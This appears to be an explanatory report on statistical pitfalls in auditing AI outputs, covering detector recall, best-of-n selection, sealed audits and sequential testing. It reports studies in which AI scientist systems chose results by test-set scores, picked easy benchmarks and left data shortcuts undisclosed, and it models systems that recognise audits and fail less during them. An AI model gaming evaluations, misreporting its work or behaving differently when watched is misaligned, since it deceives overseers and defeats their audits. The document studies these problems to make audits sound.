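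The paper also includes a test on real patients, using a breast cancer cohort. Reviewers had read all 3,336 patients' charts, so the true recall of an algorithm for detecting recurrence was known to be 63% for recurrences within three years. Tang and colleagues then repeatedly drew 125 unflagged patients at random and estimated recall as if they had seen only those charts and the flagged ones. The average estimate was 66%, but the middle 95% of estimates ranged from 45% to 87%. Directing more of the review to the riskier unflagged patients didn't reliably narrow this range, partly because the risk scores were not very good at identifying the missed recurrences.

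### A scanner study that ran short of failures

*Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* applied a similar design to AI transcripts. It tested scanners, which are language models prompted to find flaws in benchmark tasks, such as answers left where the agent can read them or tools that don't work. Human reviewers read both flagged and unflagged transcripts, aiming for 25 of each per benchmark, and the paper weighted the results to match the full set.

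The planned sample was 100 confirmed positives, enough to measure a recall of 85% to within about 8.5 points. Reviewers made 742 assessments across four kinds of flaw, and none of the four reached 100. These are the results for the scanner based on GPT-5.4:

| Flaw | Confirmed cases | Share of these flagged | Weighted recall | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent can access the answer | 62 | 84% | 70% | 58–84% |
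| Ambiguous answer format | 20 | 70% | 25% | 13–51% |
| Guessable answer | 19 | 95% | 93% | 80–100% |
| Broken tools | 10 | 90% | 74% | 42–100% |

The second row shows how much the weighting can matter. The scanner had flagged 14 of the 20 confirmed cases, an unweighted recall of 70%. But the six cases it missed came from large groups of unflagged transcripts, and reviewers had read only a small part of those groups. The weighted recall is 25%, so each missed case must have counted about seven times as much as each flagged one. The estimate therefore depends largely on six transcripts, and its interval runs from 13% to 51%.

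The true recall could be lower still. Reviewers of the test transcripts could see the scanner's verdict, and some flaws were difficult or impossible for them to find without its help. If the scanner missed such a flaw, the reviewer probably did too, and the case was counted as a correct "no flaw" instead of a miss. The paper acknowledges that human grades may contain undetected false negatives. If reviewers graded the unflagged transcripts without seeing the scanner's verdict, it couldn't influence them, but they could still miss flaws on their own.

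Planting known failures is an easier way to get enough of them. The study planted failures while developing the scanners because the natural transcripts contained few clear violations. In some planted cases, the agent had the correct solution available but still tried to do the task honestly, so the transcript showed little sign of a problem. When prompts told the agent to reveal that it had the solution, the scanners nearly always detected it, but such cases are much less realistic. Recall measured on planted failures applies to failures like the planted ones, and the study rightly left the planted cases out of its final results.

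### Comparing detectors on flagged data

Teams often test possible replacements for their detector on outputs they have already reviewed. If the old detector chose those outputs, the comparison is unfair, and which detector it favors depends on the measure.

The ROC curve, a common measure of detector performance, plots a detector's recall against its false alarm rate at every possible threshold. AUC is the area under this curve. The working paper *ROC curves and nonrandom data* (Cook, 2016) simulated a classifier whose scores had a correlation of 0.7 with the true propensity to be a positive case. Its AUC was 0.830 on random test data, but fell to 0.719 when the test data were only the half of the cases that the classifier had scored highest. Removing the low scores leaves cases with fairly similar scores, so the classifier's ranking of them is less informative and the curve moves towards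 the diagonal that represents guessing.

The same selection can also inflate the measured AUC of a second classifier whose true AUC is the same, 0.830. If its scores are uncorrelated with those of the classifier that chose the data, its measured AUC rises to 0.936. In this simulation, the two scores together account for 98% of the variation in the true propensity, so a case that the first classifier scored highly but that turned out negative usually had a low score from the second. The second classifier therefore appears excellent at spotting the first one's mistakes.

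Two good detectors are likely to be correlated, though, since both track the same thing. If each has a correlation of 0.7 with the truth and their errors are independent, their correlation with each other is $0.7 \times 0.7 = 0.49$. An appendix to the published version, *ROC curves and nonrandom data* (Cook, 2017), simulates a correlation of 0.5. The rival's AUC also falls there, but only to 0.800, so two equally good detectors would still seem to differ by about 0.08 purely because one of them chose the test data.

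The main text of the published paper gives a much lower figure, 0.683, for a rival with a supposed correlation of 0.5. This seems to come from an error in the formula for the correlation, which lacks a square root. The simulation as described has a correlation of 0.71. The simulation also makes the selecting classifier almost perfect, so the appendix result is the better guide to two comparable detectors.

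Recall at a fixed threshold has the opposite bias. The old detector has 100% recall by construction on an archive of its own flagged outputs. Suppose a new detector flags 30 of the 60 failures that the old one caught in the running example, and all 40 that the old one missed. The new detector's true recall is 70%, compared with 60% for the old one, but its recall on the archive is only 50% because the archive contains none of the 40 failures that only the new detector finds.

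It is fairer to run both detectors on the same outputs and review everything that either one flags. This gives the ratio of their recalls, because the unknown total number of failures cancels out, but not the recall of either one. Here the new detector finds 70 failures and the old one 60, so the new one's recall is 17% higher in relative terms, however many failures both have missed. Reviewers should also compare false alarms, since a detector can find more failures just by flagging more outputs.

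If only the old archive is available, Cook's statistical correction can infer the full ROC curve by assuming that the scores and the true propensity follow a joint normal distribution. In a test on wine ratings, a classifier had an AUC of 0.83 on all the test wines and 0.60 on the half it had scored highest. Using only the ratings from that half, the correction estimated the full AUC at 0.81. The result is encouraging, but it depends heavily on the normal assumption. A different kind of failure that always gets low scores would violate that assumption, and the archive would show no sign of it.

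### Retraining on what the detector found

The bias can become permanent if a team retrains a detector on the outputs it flagged. This is a case of the selective labels problem, in which a decision determines which cases get a label. Lenders face it because they learn whether an applicant repays only if they grant the loan. Cook mentions reject inference, a response from credit scoring that uses information from the unselected cases to improve the model.

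In the 10,000-output example, suppose that the detector's 60 hits are crude failures, such as an agent deleting a file, and its 40 misses are subtle ones, such as an agent inventing a test result. The 200 reviewed outputs then contain 60 crude failures, 140 good outputs and no subtle failures. Retraining on them could stop the detector from flagging most of the good outputs. If the next batch has the same mix and the detector flags the 60 crude failures and 20 good outputs, its precision rises from 30% to 75%. Its recall stays at 60%, and reviewers again see no subtle failures.

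Adding the unflagged outputs to the training data as good examples would make the problem worse. Most of those labels would be correct, but 40 would be wrong, and those 40 would be the only labels the detector ever got for subtle failures. It would become more confident in giving such outputs low scores.

Fixing the flagged failures has a similar effect on the audit's results. If the developer removes the cause of all the crude failures, the number of failures falls from 100 to 40, which is real progress. But the detector finds none of the remaining 40, so a review of its flags would show a failure rate of zero. Its recall would also have fallen from 60% to zero, even though the detector hadn't changed.

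Retraining sometimes removes a blind spot. Subtle failures may share enough features with crude ones that the detector learns to recognise both, and a noisy detector will sometimes flag a subtle failure by accident. The team has a better chance of finding subtle failures if it also checks a small random sample of unflagged outputs in every round. If it samples 300 per round and each batch contains 40 misses, the chance of finding at least one miss is 71% in the first round and about 98% within three. Samples this small will find too few misses to measure recall well, but the team needs only one confirmed example to know what kind of failure to look for.

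## The audited system chooses which output is seen

A chatbot or coding agent can write several answers to the same request and show only one. The usual method is best-of-n sampling. As *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes it, the model generates $n$ answers to a prompt, a reward model (a second model that predicts how good an answer is) scores each one, and the user gets the answer with the highest score. An auditor who reads what users saw therefore sees only the top-scoring answer to each prompt. This changes the measured failure rate even if nobody meant to influence the audit.

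### From a perfect ranker to a harmful one

The ranker is whatever scores the answers. If each of the $n$ answers fails independently with probability $p$, the formulas from the earlier four-output example still apply. The shown answer fails with probability $p^n$ if the ranker is perfect, $p$ if it is useless, and $1-(1-p)^n$ if it always puts bad answers first.

With two answers, the quality of the ranker comes down to its AUC, the chance $w$ that it scores a random good answer above a random bad one. The shown answer fails if both answers are bad, or if one is bad and the ranker picks it, so the failure rate is

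$$p^2 + 2p(1-p)(1-w) = p - p(1-p)(2w-1).$$

When $n = 2$, the shown answers are therefore better than random ones if the ranker's $w$ is above one half, and worse if it is below.

For larger $n$, this number is no longer enough. Take two rankers that give good answers an average score of 1 and bad answers an average score of 0, with normally distributed scores. Ranker A's scores have a standard deviation of 1 for both kinds of answer. Ranker B is more erratic on bad answers, where the standard deviation is 1.5. If 30% of answers are bad, the shown answers fail at these rates:

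| Answers drawn | Perfect ranker | Ranker A | Ranker B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| 4 | 0.8% | 12% | 19% |
| 16 | almost 0 | 5.6% | 22% |
| 100 | almost 0 | 2.5% | 34% |
| 1,000 | almost 0 | 1.2% | 59% |

The two rankers perform similarly on pairs of answers, with A scoring a random good answer above a random bad one 76% of the time and B 71%. But the top score among a thousand answers comes from the far upper tail, and B's bad answers extend further into that tail than its good ones.

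Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, show that with normal scores the group with the larger spread always wins in the end, whatever the averages. They estimate that bad answers catch up at around

$$n^\star = \exp\left(\frac{(\mu_c-\mu_w)^2}{2(\sigma_w-\sigma_c)^2}\right),$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the scores for correct ($c$) and wrong ($w$) answers. For ranker B this gives about 7. The formula is approximate, and B's failure rate is in fact lowest with four or five answers.

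Depending on the ranker, drawing more answers can make the failure rate keep falling, keep rising, fall and then rise, or rise and then fall. Even when the rate keeps falling, it falls much more slowly with an imperfect ranker than with a perfect one. Yano and colleagues find that an imperfect ranker's failure rate falls roughly as a power of $n$, while a perfect ranker's rate, $p^n$, falls exponentially.

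Experiments have found both the late and the immediate decline. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) used 1,000 prompts with 12,600 answers each from a small language model. A separate reward model supplied the "true" quality of every answer, and the experimenters trained rankers on its preferences. As $n$ grew, the true quality of the selected answer rose and then fell with some rankers, and fell from the start with others. According to *Evaluation of Best-of-N Sampling Strategies for Language Model Alignment* (2025), Dubois and colleagues found in 2023 that best-of-n got worse beyond $n = 16$ when a quarter of the ranker's training labels were wrong, which is about how often human annotators disagree.

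Some rankers, such as unit tests for code, only pass or fail an answer. *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (2025) points out that unit tests can miss edge cases. If 30% of answers are bad, and the tests pass every good answer and 10% of bad ones, then 4.1% of passing answers are bad ($0.03/0.73$). Drawing more answers can't push the failure rate below that, but a better test can. *T1* (2025) proves, for a simple model in which half of all answers are correct, that a verifier that rejects more of the wrong answers raises the chance that the shown answer is right.

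The formula $p^n$ also assumes that failures are independent, but real tasks differ in difficulty. Suppose each answer fails with probability 0.9 on a quarter of tasks and 0.1 on the rest. The base rate is still 30%, but with four answers and a perfect ranker, 16% of shown answers fail instead of 0.8%, because all four answers often fail on the hard tasks.

### When the shown answers are the right ones to audit

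If the product uses the same $n$ and ranker as the audited system, the failure rate of shown answers is the rate users experience. Many audits are meant to measure this rate, so they need no correction for selection.

An audit of selected outputs misleads when the product doesn't select them in the same way. A developer might draw 16 answers per question in the audit but only one in the product, to save money. With ranker A, the measured failure rate would be 5.6%, but the rate for users would be 30%. Replacing the ranker after the audit could make the measured rate similarly misleading.

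The discarded answers may also cause harm. A chat answer that nobody sees does little harm, but an agent that makes four attempts in a live environment might delete a file during an attempt it later discards. If each attempt independently has a 30% chance of doing damage, at least one of the four does damage 76% of the time. A ranker that always picks a harmless attempt when there is one would show the reviewer a damaging attempt only 0.8% of the time.

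The shown answers reveal little about the discarded ones. If a share $q$ of shown answers fail and the ranker is no worse than a random pick, the base rate lies between $q$ and $q^{1/n}$. With ranker B and $n = 4$, $q$ is 19%, so the base rate could be anywhere from 19% to 66%. To narrow this range, the auditor needs the discarded answers or a random sample of them.

### AI systems that choose their own research results

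AI scientist systems run experiments and write papers with little or no human help. They usually try several approaches and choose one to develop or report. In machine learning, researchers are supposed to set test data aside and use it once, at the end. A system that tries many methods and reports the one with the best test score will overstate how well that method works, because some of the score is luck.

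Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, tested whether two open-source systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, select results by their test scores. They invented the task, classifying strings of coloured shapes by a hidden rule, so that the underlying models could not have seen it in training. For each system, they collected 20 research projects and took five candidate results from each project, chosen so that their ranking on the training and validation data matched their ranking on the test data.

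They then made a second version of each set with the test scores reversed and everything else unchanged. The candidate with the best training and validation scores now had the worst test score. A selector that ignored test scores would choose the same candidates in both versions. Each system chose from each set ten times, for 200 trials per version.

| Candidate's rank on training and validation data | Agent Laboratory, original | Agent Laboratory, reversed | AI Scientist v2, original | AI Scientist v2, reversed |
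|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (best) | 78.5% | 43.5% | 82.0% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 8.0% | 20.5% | 8.0% | 1.0% |
| 3 | 9.5% | 11.0% | 7.5% | 3.5% |
| 4 | 3.0% | 15.0% | 2.5% | 15.0% |
| 5 (worst) | 1.0% | 10.0% | 0.0% | 49.0% |

Both systems responded to the test scores, but The AI Scientist v2 responded much more strongly. In nearly half of the reversed trials, it chose the candidate that was worst on everything except the test set.

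The 200 trials are ten repeats on each of 20 projects, so they carry less information than 200 separate projects would, but the paper's significance tests treat them as independent. The shifts are so large that this probably doesn't change the conclusion. The experiment shows what the selectors respond to but doesn't measure how much they inflate the scores in finished papers, which is a bigger limitation. The reversed sets are also odd, because a method that does worst in training and best on the test would make a careful researcher look for a bug, and ordinary projects will rarely contain such a sharp conflict.

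Luo and colleagues also asked the systems to choose four of 20 benchmarks to be tested on, without telling them how difficult each one was. When The AI Scientist v2 could see the best previous score on each benchmark, 47% of its choices came from the easiest of five difficulty levels, compared with 18% when it couldn't. Agent Laboratory chose the first four on the list 82% of the time, whatever they were. Both systems sometimes used only part of the supplied data, or data they had generated themselves, without disclosing this in their papers.

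A reader of the finished paper has little chance of noticing any of this. Luo and colleagues tested whether a language model could detect it in 200 projects, half of which had selected results by their test scores. From the paper alone, the model caught 32% of the affected projects and wrongly flagged 25% of the others, which is hardly better than guessing. With the logs and code as well, it caught 67% and wrongly flagged 27%. Even then, a journal couldn't rely on the flags, because if one submission in ten had the problem, only about 22% of flagged papers would be affected.

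### When the auditor knows how the selection works

A developer who wants a good verdict has a reason to show its best output. Whether this makes the evidence worse depends on what the auditor knows. *Strategic Sample Selection* (Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2021) compares the best of $k$ observations with a single random one. In the paper's model, an evaluator wants to learn an unknown quantity $\theta$, such as the average quality of a system's outputs. Each output's score is $\theta$ plus random noise with a known distribution. A sender who benefits from a higher verdict draws $k$ outputs and shows the highest-scoring one. The evaluator expects this, and the sender can't get a higher verdict by showing a different output.

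An evaluator who knows $k$ can subtract the average boost from selection, so the boost does no harm. What matters is how much the top score varies around its average. This depends on the shape of the noise, as its standard deviation shows:

| Noise distribution | One random output | Best of 10 | Best of 1,000 | Limit for very large $k$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 1.00 | 0.59 | 0.35 | 0 |
| Logistic | 1.81 | 1.32 | 1.28 | 1.28 |
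| Gumbel | 1.28 | 1.28 | 1.28 | 1.28 |
| Exponential | 1.00 | 1.24 | 1.28 | 1.28 |

With normal noise, the best of many is more informative than a random output, and in the limit it reveals $\theta$ exactly. With exponential noise, it is less informative. The Gumbel distribution is the borderline case. Its distribution function is $F(x) = \exp(-e^{-x})$, so the best of $k$ has the distribution

$$F(x)^k = \exp(-k e^{-x}) = F(x - \ln k).$$

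Selection moves the whole distribution up by $\ln k$ and leaves its shape alone, so an evaluator who knows $k$ neither gains nor loses.

More generally, selection helps at every $k$ if $-\log F$ is log-concave (its logarithm curves downwards) and hurts if it is log-convex. Roughly, noise with a thinner upper tail than the Gumbel's makes the top scores bunch together. Di Tillio and colleagues compare whole distributions, not just standard deviations, so they can prove the result for a broad class of decisions, including whether to approve a system.

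If the noise is normal and a single random output has a standard deviation of 1, the best of 100 outputs has a standard deviation of 0.43, about the same as the average of five random outputs. An evaluator who has little time to read might therefore ask for one output and let the sender search for a good one. But the average of all 100 would have a standard deviation of 0.1, so the sender is still withholding most of the evidence. If senders can show as many outputs as they like, in theory they end up showing all of them, because a sceptical evaluator assumes the worst about any that are missing.

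Small changes to the selection rule can change whether selection helps or hurts the evaluator. With normally distributed noise, showing the best of $k$ outputs helps, but showing only outputs that score above a fixed threshold hurts, even if the evaluator knows the threshold.

The result for normal noise also doesn't carry over to pass-or-fail verdicts. Suppose one system fails 30% of the time and another 10%, and each uses a perfect ranker to show the best of four answers. Their shown answers then fail 0.81% and 0.01% of the time. An auditor who reads 100 shown answers will find no failures 44% of the time for the worse system and 99% of the time for the better one, so finding none is only weak evidence of which system is better. In 100 random answers, the auditor would find about 30 failures from the first system and 10 from the second.

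### When the auditor doesn't know

Correcting for selection requires knowing $k$, the number of outputs the developer drew. With normal noise, an auditor who believes the developer drew 10 outputs when it drew 1,000 will overrate the system by 1.7 standard deviations, the difference between the two expected top scores.

*Strategic Sample Selection* (Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2018), an earlier version of the same work, examines evaluators who are unsure of $k$ or don't suspect any selection. Being unsure of $k$ tends to hurt the evaluator. With Gumbel noise, for example, an evaluator loses nothing if they know $k$ but always loses something if they are unsure of it. An evaluator who doesn't suspect selection is generally worse off than one who knows $k$.

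Unsuspected selection doesn't always make decisions worse than random data would. Suppose an auditor approves systems that score above a bar, thinks good and bad systems are equally likely, and considers both kinds of mistake equally bad. If the noise is symmetric and the bar is set correctly for random outputs, an auditor who sees one random output from each system might approve 20% of bad systems and reject 20% of good ones. If developers secretly show the better of two outputs, the auditor approves 36% of bad systems ($1-0.8^2$) and rejects 4% of good ones ($0.2^2$), so the two error rates still add up to 40%.

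This balance holds only at $k = 2$. When the system shows the best of four outputs, the auditor approves 59% of bad systems and rejects almost no good ones. Auditors who are initially strongly inclined to reject can also gain at higher $k$ from selection they don't suspect, because it offsets their caution. Auditors who need to estimate quality don't benefit, because their estimate is too high in every case.

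### Sealed audits

An auditor often can't verify how many outputs a developer drew or how the ranker works. The auditor can instead select outputs at random, but this takes the choice away from the audited system only if the system can't tell which outputs will be checked. Language models can behave differently when they infer that someone is testing them, and developers may try to game an audit.

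deVadoss (2026), in *Conformance as a Distribution*, proposes a sealed audit that works in four steps:

1. Before the period begins, the auditor draws a random list of positions in the coming traffic, say 400 of the next 100,000 outputs.
2. The auditor publishes a cryptographic commitment to the list. This is a string that reveals nothing about the list but that only this list will match later.
3. The system serves its users as usual, and an independent judge assesses the listed outputs afterwards.
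4. The auditor reveals the list, and anyone can check it against the commitment.

Because the list is secret, the system can't treat audited outputs differently, and because the auditor has committed to the list, they can't swap inconvenient outputs for others after seeing the results. Every output is equally likely to be on the list, and whether it is on the list is independent of everything the system could observe when it acted. The covariance between failing and being picked is therefore zero, so the share of failures among audited outputs is an unbiased estimate of the failure rate in deployment.

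To show what happens without the seal, deVadoss models an audit that uses separate test traffic. The system recognises each test with probability $d$, and when it does, its failure rate falls by a fraction $\varepsilon$. The audit then measures a failure rate of $p(1-d\varepsilon)$ instead of the true rate $p$. In the paper's example, the auditor reads 400 outputs and certifies the system if at most 11 fail, a rule designed to approve systems with failure rates below 5%.

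A system that fails 6% of the time should not pass, and in a sealed audit it has a 0.2% chance of passing. If recognising a test cuts its failure rate by 60%, its chance of passing rises to 8.7% when it recognises half of the tests and 74% when it recognises all of them. When it recognises all of them, the auditor accurately measures a 2.4% failure rate on the tests, but the system still fails 6% of the time elsewhere. Reading more test outputs would then make the auditor more likely to certify the system wrongly.

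The sealed audit depends on demanding assumptions. Someone must be able to judge outputs after the fact, which is difficult if success depends on something nobody recorded. The judge must be independent, because a developer who controls the judging can bias the result however the outputs are sampled. The judging must also leave no sign that the system could detect while it is still acting. For instance, if the auditor requests extra logs only for the listed outputs, the system might detect this.

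A sealed audit of what users received also leaves out the answers the system discarded. If those answers matter, the traffic from which the auditor draws the list has to include them.

The evidence for the method is so far entirely synthetic. deVadoss tested no language model or deployed product, and the certification rates follow from assumed values of $p$, $d$ and $\varepsilon$. These rates show how much harm recognition could do, but not how often real systems recognise audits or how much their behaviour changes. deVadoss proposes measuring this by running sealed audits on a real software agent, deliberately leaking which outputs are on the list, and seeing whether the failure rate changes.

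## Auditors choose what to check next from what they have found

Most auditors decide which outputs to check as they go, unlike in a sealed audit, where the list is fixed in advance. They might read some outputs, notice that the failures involve long documents, and open more outputs of that kind. They stop when they think they have seen enough and report the pattern that stood out most. Each of these choices depends on results they have already seen, which an ordinary significance test doesn't account for.

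### Stopping at a striking result

Suppose a developer claims that at most 10% of a system's outputs fail, and the true rate is exactly 10%. An auditor reads random outputs one at a time and tests the claim after each one. The test raises an alarm if a system with a 10% failure rate would have a 5% chance or less of producing at least as many failures as the auditor has found so far.

| Outputs read | Failures that raise an alarm | False-alarm chance, one test at this point | False-alarm chance, testing after every output |
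|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 2.8% | 2.8% |
| 8 | 3 | 3.8% | 5.4% |
| 20 | 5 | 4.3% | 9.1% |
| 50 | 10 | 2.5% | 13.5% |

By the time an auditor has checked 50 outputs, repeated testing has made a false alarm more than five times as likely as a single test would. It also distorts the estimate, because every auditor who stops at one of these alarms has seen a failure rate of at least 19%, nearly twice the true rate.

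The problem gets worse with more looks at the data. In *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules*, Pocock (1978) reports that a 5% test repeated at equal intervals has a false-alarm rate of 14% with five looks, 19% with ten and 37% with a hundred. With unlimited looks, the rate reaches 100%. Anscombe called this "sampling to a foregone conclusion" in 1954, as Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues (2022) recount in *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference*. The rate rises fastest in small samples, where each new case can change the result a lot. In simulations from *A Tutorial on Hunting Statistical Significance by Chasing N* (Szucs, 2016), testing began at six cases and the false-alarm rate passed 10% by the tenth case.

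However, *Questionable research practices may have little effect on replicability* points out that looking early also raises the chance of detecting a real effect. One way to keep this benefit while limiting false alarms is to make each test stricter. Pocock calculates that testing at a level of about 1% at each of ten looks gives an overall false-alarm rate of 5%, but the investigators have to decide on the number of looks beforehand.

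Another remedy is to stop when the estimate is precise, whatever its value. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) describes software from the UK AI Security Institute that ends an evaluation once the interval around the score is narrow enough or has almost stopped narrowing. In nine test settings, this would have saved 57% to 97% of about 2,000 planned trials, and the scores differed from the full run's by an average of 0.006 on a 0-to-1 scale. The method requires that test items be in random order and that trials within a group be interchangeable.

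The software also needs a safeguard, because an estimate from a long run of trials without a rare event looks precise too. When the measured success rate is below 1%, the software treats the interval as five times wider than it is. None of the nine settings had a rate that low, so Pilditch tested the safeguard separately.

### Evidence that stays valid at every look

Auditors who want to stop whenever they like can use an anytime-valid test, which limits the chance of a false alarm over the whole audit. Ramdas and colleagues explain such tests as betting. The auditor starts with one unit of money and bets against the developer's claim, at odds that would be fair if the claim were true. If the money grows a lot, the claim is probably false.

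In the running example, the auditor could bet that the failure rate is 30% instead of 10%. After $t$ outputs, the auditor's money is

$$E_t = \prod_{i=1}^{t} \frac{P(\text{result } i \text{ if 30\% fail})}{P(\text{result } i \text{ if 10\% fail})}.$$

An auditor can test the claim that at most 10% of outputs fail by betting against it. Each failure multiplies the auditor's money by $0.3/0.1 = 3$, and each good output multiplies it by $0.7/0.9 \approx 0.78$. If exactly 10% of outputs fail, the average multiplier is $0.1 \times 3 + 0.9 \times (0.7/0.9) = 1$, and if fewer fail, it is below 1. So if the claim is true, the auditor cannot profit on average, whatever rule they use to decide when to stop.

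Suppose the claim is true and the auditor stops on reaching 20 units. If a share $x$ of audits reach 20, they contribute $20x$ to the average final amount, which can't exceed 1, so $x$ is at most 1/20. In general, when the claim is true, the chance of ever reaching $1/\alpha$ is at most $\alpha$. This result is Ville's inequality, from 1939. A running measure is called an e-process if its average final amount can't exceed 1 when the claim is true, whatever rule the auditor uses to stop.

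The auditor now needs somewhat more failures, 6 in 20 outputs instead of 5, or 12 in 50 instead of 10. If the true failure rate is 30%, an audit needs a little over 20 outputs on average.

The true false-alarm rate can be far below the limit. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) tested whether a service was secretly answering some requests with a different model from the one it advertised. With a limit of 5% and up to 200 queries, the betting test wrongly flagged 0.45% of honest services. When 30% of answers came from a smaller or larger model of the same family, it detected the substitution more than 99% of the time, after about 28 queries on average. *The Exact Ville Identity with Applications to E-Values* (2026) shows that an auditor who commits to a maximum number of outputs can use a threshold below $1/\alpha$. If the auditor continues past that maximum, the false-alarm guarantee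 may no longer hold.

### Following the failures

The same bets work when the auditor also chooses what to check next. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) replaces the claim about average performance with the stronger claim that the system performs acceptably in every subgroup that makes up at least a share $\epsilon$ of its inputs (5% in the paper's experiments).

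In each round, the auditor picks a subgroup, draws a random input from it and bets on the result. After two failures on chemistry questions, the auditor can ask more chemistry questions. If the claim is true, chemistry is acceptable too, so the average multiplier is still at most 1. The auditor doesn't need a rule for choosing subgroups.

This freedom has limits. The auditor must define subgroups by their inputs, so they can't use a detector to pick out suspicious answers. They must also sample randomly within each subgroup. If the auditor writes the test questions instead of drawing them from real use, the test may uncover a weakness that affects fewer than 5% of real inputs.

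Zhou and colleagues let the auditor keep re-estimating the failure rate to bet on, using only earlier results. They also let the auditor spread the initial stake over many possible starting times, so that money lost while searching in the wrong places doesn't cancel out a later discovery. In their experiments, the version with both refinements detected failures most often.

A second running measure tests whether the system has passed. The hypothesis to reject is that the auditor's strategy will settle on a failing subgroup within the audit's limit of $m$ outputs. Zhou and colleagues prove that no anytime-valid test can usefully reject this hypothesis before output $m$, because the auditor might still find the failing subgroup. A pass shows that this strategy did not settle on a failing subgroup. It supports a claim about the whole system only if the strategy would eventually find any failing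 subgroup that exists.

Zhou and colleagues simulated a model's right and wrong answers to 448 science questions from the GPQA benchmark, with lower accuracy in chemistry. An auditor who knew where the weakness was could reject the claim being audited after 15 to 25 questions. Auditors who fixed their sampling plan in advance often passed systems that had a failing subgroup. An adaptive auditor, which used earlier results to predict where the model would fail, did much better.

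The adaptive auditor was also used on a real system that extracts social information, such as housing problems, from clinical notes. The system agreed with human annotators 88% of the time overall, but agreement ranged from 58% to 100% across categories, and 11 of the 28 categories were below the 83% threshold. The auditor sampled less accurate categories more often, with a rank correlation of −0.84 between a category's accuracy and how often it was sampled.

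The test on clinical notes measures detection but not false alarms, because this system did have failing subgroups. The evidence on false alarms comes from the proofs and simulations. In one simulation, the auditor usually picked the question with the lowest predicted accuracy rather than drawing at random from a large subgroup. This did no harm there because the simulated accuracy was the same for all questions of the same subject and level. With a real model, the auditor might reject the claim because of a few hard questions that together make up far less than 5% of inputs.

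Rejecting the claim shows that some subgroup fails too often, but not which one or how often. An auditor who wants to report that the system is weak in chemistry needs to check that pattern separately.

### Choosing which pattern to report

An auditor who looks at enough properties of the outputs will find one that seems correlated with failure. If ten independent properties are unrelated to errors and the auditor tests each at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false finding is $1 - 0.95^{10} \approx 40\%$. With 41 properties, it is 88%.

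Repantis and colleagues propose a procedure called JANUS for deciding which patterns to report. It has five steps:

1. The auditor fixes a list of yes/no properties, such as "the question is long", before seeing any errors in the audit data.
2. The auditor divides the outputs into a discovery set and a holdout set.
3. For each property, the auditor calculates the difference in error rate between discovery outputs with and without it.
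4. To see what chance produces, the auditor shuffles the yes/no labels among the discovery outputs many times and recalculates the difference. The shuffled properties are called decoys.
5. A property whose difference passes a threshold set by the decoys goes to the holdout set. There the difference must have the same direction and be at least ten percentage points, with enough outputs in both groups.

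The threshold is the lowest one at which an estimated 10% or less of the properties that pass do so by chance. Suppose an auditor has 10 properties and 200 decoys, and 6 properties and 8 decoys exceed some threshold. The decoys pass at a rate of 4%, so about 0.4 of the 10 properties should pass by chance. That is about 7% of the 6 that passed, which is within the 10% limit.

The first test of JANUS was the audit of 160 questions described earlier, in which the model had to look up codes in linked tables. Over both halves combined, the model got 65% of the questions with a long chain of lookups wrong, and 7.5% of the rest. Five of the six confirmed patterns involved long chains. The sixth was unexpected, with an error rate of 22.5% when the needed rows came late in their tables and 50% when they didn't. Repantis and colleagues treat this sixth pattern as specific to this experiment.

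They then tried two public benchmarks, and no pattern passed even the discovery stage. On MuSiQue, whose questions require combining facts from several paragraphs, the model got 84 of 150 right, and they tested seven properties. On LongBench v2, a test of reading long documents, the model got 56 of the 115 usable examples right, and they tested 41 properties. The search tool SliceLine did find groups of LongBench questions with error rates of up to 93%, which an auditor without a second check might well have reported.

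In an earlier version of the LongBench analysis, questions whose documents were dense in names and similar phrases had an error rate 36 points lower than the other questions in the discovery set. The difference passed that version's decoy threshold and had a p-value of 0.008 in an ordinary test. In the holdout set, the difference was only 5 points.

### False reports and missed patterns

Repantis and colleagues also tested JANUS on errors they had shuffled so that no real pattern remained, and counted how often at least one pattern still passed both stages. For comparison, they used the Benjamini–Hochberg method, a standard correction that requires smaller p-values as the number of tests grows, followed by the same holdout check. In a separate simulation, they planted one real pattern and counted how often JANUS confirmed it.

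| | Linked tables | MuSiQue | LongBench v2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| False report, JANUS | 3.3% | 2.6% | 8.5% |
| False report, Benjamini–Hochberg | 1.4% | 1.6% | 1.4% |
| Real 5-point difference confirmed | 0.9% | 1.0% | 0.4% |
| Real 15-point difference confirmed | 8.7% | 9.7% | 3.8% |
| Difference confirmed about 80% of the time | 36–37 points | 36–37 points | 46–47 points |

The high rate of false reports on LongBench v2 is mostly due to having few decoys relative to the number of properties. If all 141 differences (41 from real properties and 100 from decoys) are due to chance, the largest belongs to a real property about 29% of the time (41/141). In those cases no decoy exceeds it, so the procedure estimates that none of its findings are false and reports the property. The measured rate of false discoveries was 23%, close to this rough estimate. In a separate run, using 1,000 decoys instead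 of 100 cut false reports from 8.4% to 3.7%.

The holdout check stopped fewer than two thirds of those false discoveries. With only 60 holdout examples, a ten-point difference in the expected direction often occurs by chance. Repantis and colleagues say their check is not a significance test, and they don't claim that JANUS is better than Benjamini–Hochberg. On the real data, both methods selected the same six patterns for the linked tables and none on the benchmarks.

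The low detection rates matter more for interpreting the benchmark results, because an audit that would miss a 15-point difference more than nine times out of ten can't show that errors are spread evenly.

### Why a holdout set works, and what it costs

A pattern stands out in the discovery set partly because of luck in those outputs. That luck doesn't carry over to separate outputs, so the difference measured there is unbiased, however many patterns the auditor tried first. This holds even for patterns the auditor thought of while reading discovery transcripts, where nobody could count the alternatives. *Addressing researcher degrees of freedom through minP adjustment* similarly points out that splitting the data protects researchers who can't or won't list all the tests they ran, whereas a correction for multiple testing needs that list.

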